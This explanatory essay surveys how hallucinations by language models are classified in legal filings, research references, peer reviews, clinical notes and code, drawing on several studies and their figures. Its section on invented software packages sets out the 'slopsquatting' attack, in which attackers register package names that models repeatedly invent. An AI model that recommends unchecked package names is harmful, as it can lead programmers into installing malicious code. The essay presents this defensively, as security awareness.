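Rules for lawyers have begun to name the errors separately. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a Texas proposal under which people who sign filings would state that their citations, quotations and holdings (what the cited courts decided) are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed that lawyers verify that authorities exist and are accurate, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a court rule with similar wording. None of these rules clearly covers an accurate description of a real case that a higher court has since overturned. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a claim reliable, since a dissenting opinion can't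 support the same claims as a binding statute.

Separate names also show where automatic checking works. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed before 2022 and put errors of five kinds into half of them. They added 300 model-written statements of what cases had decided. They then gave AI models access to legal databases and asked them to find the errors. GPT-5 found the most:

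| Kind of error | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| Citation to a case that does not exist | Over 80% |
| Name of one case with the reference number of another | Over 80% |
| Right case, wrong page | 52.8% |
| Quotation with altered words | 95.2% |
| Real case that does not support the point | 83.2% |

Wrong page numbers were hard to find partly because free databases often lack the official ones. A single score for "hallucinated citations" would have hidden this problem, which better access to records could fix. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, and only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error the researchers had inserted.

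It can be hard to establish even whether a cited case exists. The test included 132 correct citations that the free database CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A judge who relied on such a tool could wrongly accuse a lawyer of inventing a case.

### References in research papers

Editors and researchers similarly need to distinguish three faults in references. A reference may cite a work that doesn't exist, cite a real work with a wrong detail such as the year, or cite a real work correctly but for a claim that the work doesn't support.

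In a 2025 study in *JMIR Mental Health*, Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders and checked all 176 references:

| Reference | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | 35 | 19.9% |
| Real, but with wrong details | 64 | 36.4% |
| Real, with correct details | 77 | 43.8% |

The error rate is therefore about 20%, or about 56% if wrong details count. Many of these details were identification numbers that led nowhere or to another paper. They waste a reader's time, but the reader can usually still find the work by its title, which is impossible when the reference is invented. Neither percentage includes the third fault, citing a real and correctly described paper that doesn't support the claim.

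The rate of invention also varied by subject, from 6% for major depression, which has a very large literature, to 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references when asked about scientific topics with a broad consensus. This pattern fits the argument that models guess more often about facts that are rare in their training text.

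Invented references have reached the published literature in large numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone was 146,932 references to works that don't exist. These references were more common in fields that adopted AI quickly and in papers by small teams of early-career researchers, and they disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

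In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the more than 4,800 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted for 2025.

An audit of this size is possible because a program can check whether a work exists. Checking whether 111 million references support the claims attached to them would mean reading the works. Invented references are therefore the best-measured fault, but not necessarily the most common or the most harmful.

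### Errors in peer reviews

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) divide errors much further in *HalluPeer*, which classifies hallucinations in peer reviews, the reports in which experts judge a paper before publication. They count a statement in a review as a hallucination if the reviewed paper contradicts it or doesn't support it, but they don't count opinions about the paper's quality.

They began with nine broad kinds of error, including wrong numbers, exaggeration and faulty reasoning. Three language models then divided each kind into narrower ones. "Number", for example, contains "year discrepancy", which contains "citation year substitution". The final classification has 205 kinds at its most detailed level.

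Lin and colleagues used it to build a test, collecting 38,063 human-written reviews of 12,000 papers from two AI conferences and having a language model insert errors of chosen kinds. The test measures how well a program finds planted errors, which may differ from the errors AI reviewers make on their own.

Finding a faulty sentence was much easier than naming the fault. The results below are F1 scores, which account for both missed errors and false alarms; 1 is the best score. The naming scores are averages over the nine broad kinds of fault.

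| Model | Finding faulty sentences | Naming the kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without special training | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on examples from the test | 0.91 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.2 did well on wrong numbers (0.66) and badly on exaggeration (0.15). This is understandable, since several labels can fit one sentence. For example, if a paper's method fails on two of three datasets and a reviewer writes that it fails on all of them, the reviewer's sentence contains a wrong number, an exaggeration and an overgeneralization. The trained model did much better, so models can learn the labels, but perhaps only as this test applies them.

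Experts also checked 1,161 real reviews and found 20 hallucinations. The trained model caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, caught 17 and flagged only 0.3% of the sound reviews. Lin and colleagues describe these reviews as human-written, so "hallucination" here means a person's factual mistake.

### Clinical notes and medical answers

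Medical researchers divide errors in ways that are hard to combine. One scheme asks what the output conflicts with, and separates conflicts with the input, the earlier conversation and the facts. In a 2025 study of AI-written notes of consultations, Elham Asgari and colleagues asked how the content had changed. Clinicians found 191 hallucinations in 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and sorted them into four kinds:

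| Kind | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, content that nobody mentioned | 82 | 43% |
| Negation, the opposite of what somebody said | 56 | 29% |
| Contextual, a mixture of unrelated topics | 33 | 17% |
| Causality, an unsupported claim about a cause | 20 | 10% |

They also judged severity, and rated 44% of the hallucinations as major because they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

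*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models* (2025) classifies hallucinations by cause instead, attributing more than 64% to faulty reasoning and the rest to gaps in knowledge. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, but the note says the patient has no allergies. This is a conflict with the input under the first scheme and a negation under the second. It can't be classified under the third without evidence about the cause. A doctor mainly needs to know that the error is major, which only Asgari and colleagues' severity rating would show.

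For their review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Sara Heydari and Zohreh Sadat Alavi narrowed 2,051 records from a database search to 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies. They concluded that differing definitions make it hard to compare studies, estimate how common hallucinations are and judge which remedies work.

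The five empirical studies differed in their tasks and in what they counted, so their results could not simply have been averaged even if they had all used the same names for errors. In one, a system with access to documents gave a better answer than a system without them 88.5% of the time. Another reported a 43.8% improvement in factual accuracy, and a third found that 75% of models overlooked reasons not to give a drug. Heydari and Alavi set out to map the evidence, so they didn't attempt a combined estimate.

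### Invented software packages

Programmers routinely install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python. A language model that writes code may refer to a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer notices, so the error seems harmless.

Invented package names are dangerous because almost anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can ask a model for code, note which packages it invents and publish harmful software under one of those names. A programmer who then follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, named this attack "slopsquatting", from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output.

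In 2024, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured the opportunity for such attacks by having 16 models write 576,000 code samples. Of the 2.23 million package names the models suggested, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

The researchers also repeated prompts that had produced invented names. In ten repetitions, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never reappeared. An attacker wants the names that come back, because other users will probably receive them too. Anyone who asks twice about an invented study can tell something is wrong because the answers change, but a programmer who asks again for a package may get the same false name and take this as confirmation.

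Looking up a reference usually shows whether a model invented it, but this check can fail for software packages. A court case listed in an official database exists, but a package listed in a registry may be one that an attacker recently put there. Programmers also have to check who published the package and how long it has been available, or install only from an approved list. This is a good argument for a separate name, since someone who knew the problem only as "hallucination" might stop after confirming that the package exists.

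### Agreement between annotators

Specific labels are useful only if people apply them consistently. In 2021 Artidoro Pagnoni, Vidhisha Balachandran and Yulia Tsvetkov had annotators judge sentences from machine-written summaries. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual but only 0.39 on the kind of error. Raters in the clinical study that looked for causes reached moderate agreement.

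Low agreement among the people labelling answers limits what readers can learn from a table of error types. If one model seems to make more reasoning errors than another, the difference may come from the labellers. A single count of all errors is more reliable, but developers can't use it to work out what to fix.

Many studies don't give readers enough information to judge this. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024:

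| Agreement between annotators | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| High | 20 |
| Medium | 15 |
| Low | 2 |
| Not reported | 27 |

Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers who found poor agreement between annotators may not have reported it. Only eight evaluations gave all ten details that the survey looked for, such as the definition, the number of annotators and their instructions. Five did not define hallucination, and only six showed that the annotators had received examples. Examples matter most for fine-grained labels, because the difference between "exaggeration" and "overgeneralization" is hard to convey in a definition. The survey did not measure agreement on its own labels either, though two of its authors rechecked every label.

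### Overlapping labels and competing lists

Errors often belong to several kinds. A citation can have both the wrong case name and a false quotation, and Liu and colleagues allow for this in their definitions. But they put only one error into each citation, which makes scoring simpler than with real filings. Allowing several labels for one error is more accurate, but the label counts then add up to more than the number of faulty citations.

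More detailed lists also take more work to keep their labels distinct. The classification of peer-review errors had about 86,800 possible pairs of labels. Language models narrowed these to 434 pairs that might overlap, and people then had to decide whether to merge each pair.

The number of lists keeps growing. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for AI systems that do legal work, lists 19 kinds of error in its first layer alone. One covers citations to the right article of a statute but the wrong paragraph. Its "source fabrication" corresponds roughly to Charlotin's "fabricated" and to Liu and colleagues' "non-existent citation", but the finer labels have no obvious equivalents, so two teams can use precise terms and still be unable to compare their results.

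It makes sense to separate two kinds of error only when someone would respond to them differently. Hicks's four legal errors are worth separating because each needs a different check. A wrong citation year and a wrong event year in a peer review probably aren't, since a reader would look up both in the same way. Separating them may still help a researcher who wants to plant a wide range of errors in a test.

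### When nobody knows the cause

Names that identify the cause of an error are harder to use outside research. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, of which 466 listed the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A court that doesn't know which program produced an invented case can't find out whether the program lacked a fact or failed to recall it.

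People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database. Many of them can't afford a commercial legal database, and some don't know that an assistant can invent a case. They need a word for the general problem before they can look for a particular form of it, and "hallucination" is the one they have most likely heard. Charlotin uses it in the database's title and uses specific labels for the entries. A warning to users can also combine the general word with specific checks, for example that the assistant may hallucinate, so they should make sure that each case exists and read it.
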